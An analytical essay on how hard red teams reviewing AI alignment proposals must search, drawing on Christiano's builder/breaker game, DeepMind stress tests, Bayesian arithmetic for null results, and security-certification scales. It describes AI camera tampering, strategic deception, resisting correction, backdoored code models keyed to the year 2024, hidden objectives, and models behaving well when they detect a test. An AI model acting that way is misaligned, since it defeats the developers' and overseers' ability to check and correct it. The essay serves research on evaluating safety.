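# Which adversary's search effort a red team must match when it reviews an alignment proposal

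## How alignment proposals are attacked, and when the attack stops

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their developers intend. A *proposal* for solving it is an objective to train a system on, a training scheme, or an argument that one of these is safe. Researchers usually cannot test a proposal on the systems it is for, because those systems do not exist yet. Instead, they attack it on paper or on smaller stand-in models, looking for a way it fails. The people or AI systems that do this are the proposal's *reviewers*, or *red team*.

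If the reviewers find a failure, the proposal goes back for repair. Otherwise, someone has to decide when they have looked long enough, which depends on who or what may later search the proposal for flaws. Here, *adversary* means any such searcher, whether or not it intends harm.

### One side proposes, the other breaks

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) of the Alignment Research Center describes his work as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He worries most about what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. A *failure story* is an outline of how a proposal leads to such an AI. One story that holds up is enough to rule out a proposal.

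In December 2021 Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set the routine out as a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". Their builder was trying to make a predictive model report what it knows about events off camera, but the moves carry over to other problems:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a possible world in which the strategy might fail.
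3. The builder says what well-behaved system training should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a badly behaved system that training could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible, by asking for more detail and looking for contradictions in it.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy.

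One of Christiano's examples starts with an AI that watches the world through cameras and acts through motors. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions, ask people to rate the predicted videos, and train a second model to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for plans whose predicted videos would get high ratings.

In the failure story, the predictive model comes to understand the world better than the raters do. Some of the plans it can evaluate acquire influence in ways that no human would notice on the video, and some of those use the influence to tamper with the cameras. Tampered footage can look much better than any future the AI could really bring about, so a search for the best-rated video settles on a tampering plan. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain. The story contradicts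 nothing he knows about the world, which is enough under his rules for it to count against the proposal.

The builder then revises the proposal to give the raters machine-learning assistants that point out consequences they missed. The breaker replies that the AI's world model came from an enormous search over physical models, and that nobody can split this search into pieces small enough to hand to an assistant. Facts about off-screen events may therefore stay hidden from both raters and assistants. A further proposal, imitative generalization, searches only for world models that a person can understand and that still predict the video. The breaker responds by imagining an AI that models everything at the level of atoms and never represents the larger facts people care about.

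The builder successfully objected that the story as told was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But a revised story, in which the AI's concepts are merely simpler than human ones and alien to them, avoided the contradiction, so Christiano went back to improving or replacing the proposal.

A failure story can always be given more detail, since nobody can describe a world completely. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah asked how to tell when a failure story is compelling enough to abandon a proposal. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it is not. He makes it more concrete wherever it looks weak, but only "a bounded number of times" before he accepts it, so a story that nobody has refuted counts against the proposal.

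Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for setting the bar so low. They fear that a method that works on human-level AI could break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also expect to work faster on simplified extreme cases than on messy realistic ones. These reasons are separate, and the forum post *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often conflate different reasons for assuming the worst.

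The habit has a drawback. A commenter on a later post, *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, complained that the game makes researchers assume one speculative danger after another until they are considering only a tiny, contorted set of possible solutions. In the commenter's example, developers reward an agent for approaching a diamond. A breaker says that the agent might learn to model and manipulate the feedback process, and people conclude that basic reinforcement learning cannot work, when they could be running experiments to find out which training conditions lead to that manipulation. The post's author replied that the builder can answer with exactly such arguments. The rules do allow this, but the complaint was at least as much about how people play.

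The complaint is about reviewers wrongly rejecting proposals. But a low bar for what counts as a failure helps them avoid passing a broken proposal, because a review that finds nothing even when far-fetched stories count has checked for more possible failures than one that counts only likely ones.

### Where Christiano would stop

Christiano writes that he doesn't "expect to literally have a proof-of-safety." At best, he expects some convincing arguments and some years in which people have tried and failed to find a plausible failure story. He guesses there is a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looks this good.

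Years of failed attacks would complete the pen-and-paper stage of review, but they would not clear a system for use. He expects the applied work that follows to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked him what more he would want before letting a system become potentially superintelligent. His answer included proofs of whichever key properties can be proved, tests on inputs chosen by a red team, and measurements of how behaviour changes with scale. He would also alter the training procedure in ways that seem as bad as possible while the argument for safety still applies, and test the resulting systems.

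How demanding is this, compared with what a reviewer might ask? A commenter under the same post listed five standards.

| Standard | The reviewers are satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Naive | someone can tell a story about how the proposal works |
| Typical-case | they have tried hard to think of failures, and failure does not look like the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case | they have tried hard and can think of no plausible failure |
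| Ordinary paranoia | they have tried hard and can think of no failure that is logically and physically possible |
| Security mindset | they can also argue, from concrete premises that are each very likely true, that the proposal will not fail |

The commenter expected many AI companies to settle for the naive standard and the better ones to reach the typical-case standard, and thought Christiano himself used the worst-case standard. Christiano saw little difference between worst-case and ordinary paranoia. He replied that plausibility is a spectrum and that nobody needs to draw a firm line on it, so long as the best remaining failure story keeps getting less plausible until it is obviously absurd. He thought the security mindset was qualitatively further away, and expected experiments to replace more and more of the theory on the way there.

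From the typical-case row down, the standards in the table count increasingly far-fetched failures against a proposal, and the last row adds a positive argument. The required effort doesn't change. Every standard except the naive one requires reviewers to try hard, but none specifies how hard. One team could meet the worst-case standard in an afternoon and another in ten years, and both would report the same thing.

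### Two rules for stopping

Another comment under the post puts the method into logical form. The builder wants to establish that some proposal *x* is safe in every plausible world *y*:

∃*x* ∀*y* Safe(*x*, *y*)

The procedure starts with any *x* and looks for a world in which *x* is unsafe. It adds that world to a list, finds a new *x* that is safe in every world listed so far, and repeats until there is no world in which the current *x* is unsafe. Computer scientists use the same loop to write and check programs. In suitable cases, software can establish that no counterexample remains, but people reviewing an alignment proposal can generally establish only that they did not find one.

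Under an *exhaustion-based stopping rule*, review ends only when the reviewers have ruled out every possible failure. Under an *effort-bounded stopping rule*, it ends after a stated amount of competent effort has found no failure. A search that ends without finding a failure is a *null result*.

Christiano stops looking for attacks after a limited effort, loosely set at "some years". Ordinary paranoia is severe, but its search is also limited by effort, because reviewers who say "we can think of nothing possible" may still have missed an attack. Only the security mindset tries to rule out every possible attack, and its argument succeeds only if the premises are true and the reasoning has no hole.

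One reader pointed out that Christiano was asking for a proposal with no failure anyone can think of, which is weaker than a proposal with no failure. Christiano answered that the distinction hardly matters until some proposal meets the weaker standard, which felt a long way off to him. Once one does, researchers would try to explain why no failure story could exist. Success might give them a strong security argument, but Christiano would not require it before moving on. Without it, they would keep looking for a failure story or a reason none exists, while giving more weight to applied work.

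There is reason to doubt that anyone could meet that condition. A commenter in the same discussion argued that reviewers cannot consider every circumstance, even with AI help. Training may leave a system with a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in another. Ruling this out would take a proof that assumes nothing about what the system will encounter, which the commenter thought close to impossible. If that is right, then under an exhaustion-based rule, reviewers of a system at work in the open world could never stop, and any review that does end stops after some amount of effort, whether or not anyone stated that amount.

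The kind of objection a breaker raises can also help reviewers decide when to stop. According to *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, early objections should rule out whole families of proposals at once. A breaker who has only fiddly technical objections left probably finds the plan plausible on its own terms, though this is still one breaker's opinion.

### What counts as effort

A *search budget* is the total effort available to a searcher. Its five parts are hours, computing power, attempts, skill and access. Hours are the easiest to report but are not very informative alone, since a month of an expert's work differs from a month of a beginner's. Computing power matters once reviewers train test models or automate part of the search. Attempts are the separate failure stories, inputs or scenarios they try. Access is what they may see and change, from a written description of the proposal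 to the training data and the inside of a trained model.

A red team's access can decide whether it finds a flaw. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and to avoid revealing it. Several teams that did not know the objective then audited the model. Some found it, relying heavily on samples of the training data, but the team without access to the data failed. Had that team been the only one, its null result would have looked like evidence that the model had no hidden objective.

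### Stress tests at Google DeepMind

Shah and colleagues call their version of adversarial review an alignment stress test. The red team starts from the safety argument for an alignment scheme and picks a key property the argument relies on. It then tests whether the property holds, including in the worst circumstances it can construct. A counterexample means the scheme has a vulnerability. The red team may choose any detail the argument leaves open. For example, if someone claims that training on human feedback makes models honest but doesn't say in which deployments, the red team may search every possible deployment for one in which the model lies.

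They cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues as an example. It tested the assumption that if a model behaves badly on some set of inputs, standard reinforcement learning can train the bad behaviour away. The researchers built coding models that inserted security flaws only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, then trained them in the usual way to be helpful, honest and harmless. The models kept inserting the flaws. This single constructed case was enough to show that developers cannot rely on the assumption.

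A single failed attack supports a proposal less than a successful one counts against it. Shah and colleagues warn that stress tests have more power to establish vulnerabilities than guarantees, because an attack method unknown to the red team might have exposed a failure. When a well-incentivized and well-resourced team finds no counterexample, they count this as "some evidence" of robustness. How much evidence depends on what "well-resourced" means, which they don't quantify.

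They do propose making the test more conservative by giving the red team advantages that no real attacker would have. They explain why in their discussion of misuse, where the adversary is a person. A bad actor might put in much more effort than the red team can, so the red team gets full knowledge of the safeguards or faces safeguards that the developers have deliberately loosened. Keeping the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards also reduces the risk that both have the same blind spots.

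This uses extra access to make up for the red team's missing hours. The trade is sensible, but nobody has worked out how much access makes up for a given number of hours, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot yet translate the measured difficulty of an attack into overall risk. Extra access also does little to help with a method that nobody on the team has thought of.

### Three adversaries

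To decide how much effort to spend, reviewers need some idea of the search they are trying to anticipate. Human attackers would look for ways to misuse or subvert a system, with skills much like the reviewers' own and possibly far more time. The *optimization pressure* of training is the degree to which training selects behaviour for scoring well on the objective. It involves no intent, but over a very large number of trials it can favour behaviour that exploits a flaw in the objective. A future model might search its own situation for loopholes more skilfully than any reviewer, and some people conclude that human reviewers' failure to find a flaw proves little about what such a model would find.

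Suppose ten specialists attack a proposal for two years and find nothing. If the adversary is a group of people with similar skills and time, that result is a fair guide to how they would do. If the adversary is a training run, the result is weaker evidence that training won't find a flaw, because the specialists may have tried a few thousand ideas and training makes vastly more trials. If the adversary is a more capable model, the value of the result depends on whether more time would have led the specialists to the flaws such a model could use.

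## What a search that finds nothing shows

When ten specialists attack a proposal for two years and find nothing, their result supports the proposal only if a flawed proposal would have been less likely to survive than a sound one. If the team would probably have found nothing even in a flawed proposal, the result is weak evidence. Any view about how hard reviewers should look relies on some simple probability.

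### How far a null result moves the odds

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is its probability if the system is flawed, divided by its probability if the system is sound. To update on the result, a reviewer multiplies the odds that the system is flawed by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

Suppose one trial finds a failure with probability *q*₁ in a flawed system and *q*₀ in a sound one. The second number can be above zero, because a "sound" system may be one that fails acceptably rarely, and because reviewers sometimes raise false alarms. If *n* independent trials all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

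[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to a benchmark of 520 prompts designed to draw harmful answers from a language model. In one example, an unsafe model answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model once in 2,000. If all 520 answers are harmless, the ratio is 0.77, and a reviewer who began at even odds would lower the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 44%. The drop is small because even the unsafe model had a 59% chance of passing. If both models answered harmfully ten times as often, 520 harmless answers would give a ratio of 0.07 and lower the probability to about 7%.

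The work is a July 2026 preprint by a single author at the research arm of the security firm APIsec. Kaur assumes the harm rates rather than measuring them, and claims no new mathematics. But the arithmetic is easy to check, and the figures above are calculated correctly.

How low the ratio should be depends on the stakes. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts at even odds that the model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should want a ratio of 0.01 or less. If an unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials. If the unsafe model fails once in 10,000 prompts and the acceptable one again half as often, it takes about 92,000.

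A clean run of 520 harmless answers does support the more modest claim, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on fewer than one prompt in 174. But this limit holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Kaur points out that a model could fail constantly on a kind of prompt that the benchmark hardly contains, and an adversary can search for those prompts.

Kaur also finds that when failures are common enough, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The comparison is a little odd, because a model that fails on 1% of prompts should fail about five times in 520, so even one failure favours the safer model. The finding seems to contradict Shah and colleagues' warning that stress tests are better at establishing vulnerabilities than guarantees, but the warning still applies when a single confirmed failure is enough to reject a proposal, as in Christiano's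 method.

### Why a high success rate isn't enough

When a red team finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how differently the team performs against flawed and sound systems, not on how often it breaks systems overall. Kaur calls this difference discrimination.

Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. One attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the ratio is 0.11. A benchmark with the one-in-1,000 failure rate would need about 4,400 prompts to match that. Another kind of campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, and it takes five of these finding nothing to bring the ratio down to 0.13. If a campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, the ratio is 1, however high the success rate.

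The same trade-off affects people who attack a written proposal. Christiano's low bar for failure stories raises both *q*₁ and *q*₀, because reviewers catch more real flaws but also reject more sound proposals. Suppose a lower bar raises *q*₁ from 50% to 90%. The ratio for a null result then improves from 0.5 to 0.2 if *q*₀ rises from zero to 50%, but worsens from 0.5 to 0.67 if *q*₀ rises from zero to 85%.

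Kaur recommends estimating *q*₁ with a positive control, in which reviewers run the same attack on a model they know has the flaw. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. The experiment in which Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective is such a control and suggests that *q*₁ may be low for teams without the training data.

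Software testers can plant errors in a program to estimate what share of the real ones they have found. If they find 70 of 100 planted errors, they have perhaps found 70% of the real ones too. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warns in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a chapter of his 2008 textbook, that this assumes the unknown errors resemble the known ones, and that reality is almost always worse. Testers can also use the overlap between two people's findings to estimate how many errors remain.

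The other rate, *q*₀, is harder to measure. Measuring it would require a proposal known to be sound, and alignment researchers don't have one.

### Two searchers and one flaw

A reviewer who knows how likely a flaw is still needs to know whether the adversary would find it. A model with two searchers can illustrate this, though its numbers do not come from any real review.

Suppose a proposal has exactly one flaw, which reviewers find at an average rate *r* per unit of effort. After effort *T*, they have missed it with probability e^(−*rT*). Then the adversary searches. The *budget ratio*, *k*, is the adversary's search budget divided by the reviewers', after adjusting for skill. The adversary misses the flaw with probability e^(−*krT*), so the chance that the flaw survives review and the adversary then finds it is

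e^(−*rT*) × (1 − e^(−*krT*)) = e^(−*rT*) − e^(−(1+*k*)*rT*)

Nobody knows *r* for an undiscovered flaw, but the worst value can be calculated. Reviewers nearly always catch a flaw that is easy to find, and neither side finds one that is extremely hard to find, so the most dangerous flaw is somewhere in between. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows that this flaw has *rT* = ln(1 + *k*)/*k*, which gives the following results.

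| Budget ratio *k* | Chance that reviewers miss the worst-case flaw | Chance that the adversary then finds it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/36 | 37.3% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 1/10 | 38.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 78.7% | 90.9% | 71.5% |
| 100 | 95.5% | 99.0% | 94.5% |

Matching the adversary's effort is not enough, because it still leaves a 25% chance that the reviewers miss the worst-case flaw and the adversary finds it. If the adversary puts in ten times as much effort as the reviewers, that chance rises to about 72%. To hold it to 1%, the reviewers need about 36 times the adversary's effort. Beyond that, each further tenfold cut in the risk takes about ten times as much effort.

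Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, derived the same formula for software. They asked how likely a program with one defect is to run for a further time *t* without failing, after testers have spent time *T* on it. When the two periods are equal, the worst case is a 75% chance of no failure, which corresponds to the 25% in the table. (For use that lasts 10 and 100 times as long as testing, their own table prints 0.265 and 0.55, but their formula gives 0.285 and 0.055.)

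The 25% is a forecast made before the review, and it assumes that the proposal has a flaw of the worst-case difficulty. If the reviewers then find nothing, the adversary's chance of finding the flaw, if it exists, rises to 50%, because the cases in which the reviewers caught it are ruled out. But the null result also makes it less likely that the flaw exists. Someone who began by thinking a flaw as likely as not should now put its probability at one in three, which leaves a one in six chance that the adversary finds it.

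According to Bishop and Bloomfield, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar answer for software without considering a worst case. They began by treating all failure rates as equally likely. On that assumption, a program that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

Good reasons to expect no flaw can lower the worst-case forecast more than extra search effort can. If the chance of any flaw is only 10%, matching the adversary's budget brings the forecast down to 2.5%, and it can't exceed 10% even if the adversary's effort is unlimited. Bishop and Bloomfield acknowledge that a strong belief that there are no flaws is hard to justify, and they suggest that testers who hold it might still plan for one defect.

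### Skill, and flaws out of reach

An adversary who finds flaws ten times as fast as the reviewers is as dangerous as one who searches ten times as long. Skill therefore multiplies the budget ratio. An adversary who is ten times as fast and searches ten times as long has *k* = 100.

Reviewers can also raise the ratio by not fixing a failure the first time they see it. Bishop and Bloomfield divide the review effort by the number of times reviewers have to see a failure before they fix it. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, cites a study by Adams in which IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating system the eighth time customers reported them. If reviewers were that slow, a matched budget would give *k* = 8, and the worst-case risk would rise from 25% to 68%.

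The skill gap can also vary from flaw to flaw. Two teams may be equally good on average, yet one may find a particular flaw ten times as fast because it knows the right method. For that flaw, *k* is 10 even when the budgets match. Anderson notes that after one person has tested a program until it appears very reliable, a second tester can quickly find several bugs.

Reviewers also cannot assume that the adversary's budget will stay the same after the review ends. In the early 1990s Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and students in Germany, who could no longer watch it legally, worked hard to break the encryption. Attack tools also improve. Anderson's later textbook chapter *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020) describes laboratories that look for flaws in locks and alarms until a fixed budget runs out. In 2000 such a laboratory might have required a lock to resist picking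 for ten minutes but not tested another way of opening it, which good tools had made a serious threat by 2010.

If the reviewers' rate *r* is zero, the flaw is *out of reach*, meaning they would not find it with any amount of their own effort. Since e⁰ = 1, it is certain to survive their review, and their null result has a likelihood ratio of 1 for that flaw. Even spending 36 times the adversary's effort would not change this.

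When *r* is zero, only something that raises it can help, such as new access, better tools or different people. The null result alone doesn't show whether *r* was zero for the team that audited Marks and colleagues' model without the training data, or whether the team just needed more time.

If a future model only searches faster than people, its budget ratio is large but finite, so reviewers could in principle make up the difference with more effort. No amount of effort would be enough if the model could also find flaws that reviewers are unable to find.

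### Why many flaws favour the attacker

An adversary needs only one flaw, so every additional one improves its chances. With matched budgets and flaws of worst-case difficulty, the chance that the adversary finds at least one that the reviewers missed rises from 25% with one flaw to 76% with five separate flaws. The effort reviewers need to hold this risk to 1% grows roughly in proportion to the number of flaws, from about 36 times the adversary's effort for one flaw to about 366 times for ten.

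Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives an extreme hypothetical example in which a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and has a day job, tests the product for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the British Army's computers and needs to learn of each bug before Paddy does, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

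On these figures, Paddy can expect to find about one bug in the first year. Brian has a 1% chance of finding any given bug, including Paddy's, so he finds about 10,000 in total. Anderson originally printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which are ten times too high for his inputs and would fit 100 million hours of testing a year. He gave 10,000 and 1% when he reused the example in 2008. The error overstated the defender's chances, so correcting it strengthens his point.

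The 2008 version, in *System Evaluation and Assurance*, gives the defence another 50,000 computer science graduates, for a total of 100 million hours a year. After ten years and a billion hours, the defence has a 63% chance of having found any particular bug, though Anderson writes that it will find the attacker's. By then the attacker has found about ten bugs, and the chance that the defence has found all ten is about 1%.

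Brian has 10,000 times Paddy's budget. If there were only one flaw, that advantage would hold the worst-case risk below 0.004%. It achieves very little when there are a million flaws, because after Brian has found and fixed 10,000 of them, about 990,000 are left, and Paddy needs an average of 1,010 hours to find one instead of 1,000.

If a product instead had a single bug that took 1,000 hours to find on average, Paddy would, at the start, expect to find it about as quickly as before. But Brian does more than 1,000 hours of testing every hour, so he would probably find and fix the bug on the first day.

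Real software improves slowly for the same reason. The chance that a particular bug remains falls exponentially with testing time. The failure rate of a large program with many bugs falls much more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to total testing time, so testers must double that time to halve the rate. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed that after testing time *t* the expected failure rate of a program that started with *N* bugs is at most *N*/(e*t*). Testers have probably fixed any bug that causes frequent failures by then, and a bug that causes few adds little to the rate. Anderson and two colleagues later showed that, under certain assumptions, this slow decline is the expected behaviour as well as the worst case.

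Anderson considers whether the defender can overcome this disadvantage. Even if only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy just needs 100 helpers, which still takes far fewer resources than the defence. But a single fix might remove a large class of bugs, such as when a new compiler blocks a common type of error. Engineers can also make the critical part of a system small enough for testers to find all its bugs.

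Alignment proposals can resemble either the product with one bug or the product with a million. Reviewers working on paper are usually looking for a few deep flaws, so a long, competent search that finds none can be strong evidence, provided the reviewers were able to find such flaws. A trained model that has to behave well on every possible input is more like the product with a million bugs. It may fail on an enormous number of inputs, each so rare that fixing the ones reviewers find barely slows down the next attacker. Years of failed attacks could therefore be decent evidence that an objective has no fundamental flaw, but little evidence about whether a model trained on it has any dangerous inputs.

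### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Both formulas assume independent trials, so they make a null result look stronger than it is when the trials resemble one another. Benchmark writers often produce many variants of a few templates, and a model that resists one variant will probably resist the others. Kaur gives a standard correction. If prompts come in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. An expert who adapts each prompt to the previous answer has run one trial, even if the attack took a hundred prompts. A second trial requires a new attack started from scratch, preferably by someone else.

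Different reviewers may also miss the same flaws. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system* summarises a theory by Eckhardt and Lee that programs written by separate teams for the same task may fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder for any programmer to handle correctly. Likewise, a flaw that one reviewer has missed is probably hard to find, so a second reviewer is more likely to miss it. Ten specialists with the same training may therefore find only as many flaws as a much smaller number of independent searchers would.

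The two-searcher model also assumes that fixing a flaw never creates another. But Anderson writes that software engineers expect rewriting code to bring back about 20% of the old bugs unless automated tests catch them. He had estimated that the first edition of his own textbook contained about three dozen errors of substance, and over seven years he learned of sixteen. He guessed that the second edition also had about three dozen, since he had probably made new mistakes while revising and adding material.

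In the builder and breaker game, the builder revises the proposal after every successful attack, and reviewers have not yet searched the new parts for flaws. If a team attacks successive versions for two years but the builder made the last major change two months ago, the team has searched the parts that change introduced for only two months. The years without a plausible failure story that Christiano asks for should therefore start after the last important revision.

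Unlike a written proposal, a trained model might behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, using a positive control that doesn't will make the attack seem better at distinguishing flawed models from sound ones than it is. The trials also stop being independent, because recognising the evaluation can change the model's behaviour in all of them. Suppose a flawed model has a 50% chance of recognising the evaluation and behaving well throughout, while a sound model always passes. A flawed model then passes at least half the time, so the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.5, even after a million clean trials.

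## The case for matching human attackers

The budget ratio is useful only if someone can estimate the adversary's budget. That is hard for a training run or a model nobody has built yet, but human attackers already exist. They have limited money, hours and equipment, and investigators can study what earlier attackers achieved. Reviewers who choose a human adversary can therefore say in advance how much effort is enough, and stop when they reach that amount.

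Security engineers have long worked this way. Laboratories use Common Criteria, an international standard, to test the security of products such as smartcards and firewalls. Version 1.0 of its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* appeared in August 1999. The laboratory tests the product against an attacker of a stated strength rather than against every conceivable attack, and the certificate covers no more than that.

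### Points for an attack

Evaluators rate an attack by its *attack potential*, roughly the effort and resources needed to find and exploit a weakness. Under Common Criteria's *CEM:2022*, they score five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Lowest score | In between | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day: 0 | one month: 4; three months: 10 | over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | layman: 0 | proficient: 3; expert: 6 | experts in several fields: 8 |
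| Knowledge of the product | public: 0 | restricted: 3; sensitive: 7 | critical: 11 |
| Access to the product | unlimited, or none needed: 0 | easy: 1; moderate: 4 | difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4; bespoke: 7 | several bespoke kinds: 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Access is "difficult" if the attack requires at least a month with the product or at least 100 copies of it.

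An attack that scores 0–9 points is rated Basic, 10–13 Enhanced-Basic, 14–19 Moderate, 20–24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. To reach the top level of certification, a product must resist every attack up to and including High. If an evaluator breaks it with a 21-point attack, it fails that level but can still pass the one below, which only requires resisting attacks up to Moderate.

One example is a terminal protected by a short PIN. In the worst case the user picks four digits, and the rules against repeated digits and simple sequences leave 5,026 possibilities. The terminal allows an average of one guess a minute, so an attacker needs about 42 hours on average. A layman could do this with ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge, and the attack scores one point.

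The method also sets a stopping point based on the attacker's effort. When evaluators certify a product against Moderate attackers, they don't have to test for weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could exploit, but if they find one, they report it as a "residual vulnerability". They don't have to spend as many hours as the attacker would, because they can often estimate what the full attack would take instead of carrying it out. At the two highest levels, they must also search all the design evidence according to a plan, so a pass reflects more than a few failed guesses.

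Other products have their own versions of the scheme. In the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), evaluators give one score for finding an attack and another for exploiting it, then add the two. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes another version, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025).

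### Rating a review team

Common Criteria rates attacks rather than teams, but the ten specialists who attack an alignment proposal for two years can be given the score of the most demanding attack they could carry out. Suppose they come from several fields, the developers share their most closely held information, and the team has constant access to test models and builds its own software for attacking those models. The team then scores 19 for time, 8 for expertise, 11 for knowledge, 10 for access and 7 for equipment, a total of 55.

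This is far into Beyond High, but one expert who works alone for seven months with public information and a laptop also reaches Beyond High, with a score of 19 + 6 = 25. The scale doesn't count the number of people or any time beyond six months, so it can't distinguish a good alignment review from an excellent one. It is better at identifying a weak review. The same ten specialists would score 12, which is Enhanced-Basic, if they had one month and only the published proposal.

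A high score also doesn't show how thoroughly the team searched, because a team that could carry out a 55-point attack may still have missed a 15-point one.

The points put different resources on one scale, which Google DeepMind's stress tests don't do. An attack that needs sensitive internal documents scores 7, the same as one that takes two months. But reviewers can't work out from this how many hours they would save if the developers gave them the documents. Common Criteria also states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology. A version for alignment proposals would need its own numbers.

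### RAND's five attackers

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, took a similar approach in *Securing AI Model Weights*. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. After consulting experts, RAND sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) later applied the same categories to the theft of research ideas in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

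| Category | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one, with limited expertise | several days | $1,000 | hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | one capable professional | several weeks | $10,000 | individual professional hacker |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals | several months | $1 million | major criminal group |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | a year | $10 million | foreign intelligence agency |
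| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | top-priority operation by a leading state |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and expertise but much better access.

The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each one was for each category of attacker. They then defined five security levels, one per category, and generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which attackers could use the method it blocks. A company can choose the attacker it wants to withstand and look up roughly which measures that requires.

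RAND's scale counts people, so it can distinguish reviews that Common Criteria puts in the same band. The ten specialists put in 20 person-years, compared with about three for an OC3 group of ten working for four months, 100 for an OC4 operation, and thousands for an OC5 operation. If everyone is equally skilled and only hours matter, the two-searcher model gives a worst-case risk of about 6% against the OC3 group and 58% against the OC4 operation. A claim to have matched human attackers therefore means little unless the reviewers specify which attackers they matched.

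The estimates are also least certain for the strongest attackers. RAND's experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The report gives several reasons why it may underestimate the threat. Many state operations never become public, and a state that has already built its tools pays far less for its next attack than for its first. The feasibility scores also describe a single operation, while the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

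### The argument against perfectionism

Anderson's example of the attacker who needs only one bug in a million resembles the common security saying that attackers need just one vulnerability while defenders have to be perfect. Gaynor argues in *The worst truism in information security* that the saying is false and harmful. If one vulnerability makes a system insecure, and every large system has at least one, then no large system is secure. A standard that every system fails can't help anyone choose between systems or decide which defence to pay for.

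Gaynor instead proposes an economic standard, under which defenders are winning if an attack costs more than it is worth. By this standard, it makes sense to isolate programs, so that breaking into one gives an attacker less, and to store passwords in a form less useful to a thief, even though neither measure removes any bugs. Monitoring even reverses the saying, because an intruder who makes one mistake may get caught.

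The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar distinction in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. He calls code without vulnerabilities an impossible goal, but thinks AI tools could help developers produce code without any that are easy to find.

The same argument applies to alignment. If reviewers reject every proposal that might have an undiscovered flaw, they will reject them all, and a developer who is going to train a system anyway will learn nothing about which proposal to use. Reviewers who measure their search against a stated attacker can at least report that one proposal survived far more attack effort than another.

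This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't show that human attackers are the right adversary. Reviewers could match their effort to a training run or a future model and still have a standard that some proposals pass. The economic version also works only if the attacker gives up when the cost is too high and defenders estimate the attacker correctly. Gaynor warns that defenders who underestimate the attacker may conclude, after careful analysis, that an unsafe system is safe enough.

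### Claims that human attackers can't test

Some safety claims are about human attackers. A developer might claim that outsiders can't steal the weights, that users can't get the model to help with a crime, or that an employee can't secretly alter the training data. In each case the adversary is a person or group with a budget, so a failed attack by a comparable red team is directly relevant to the claim.

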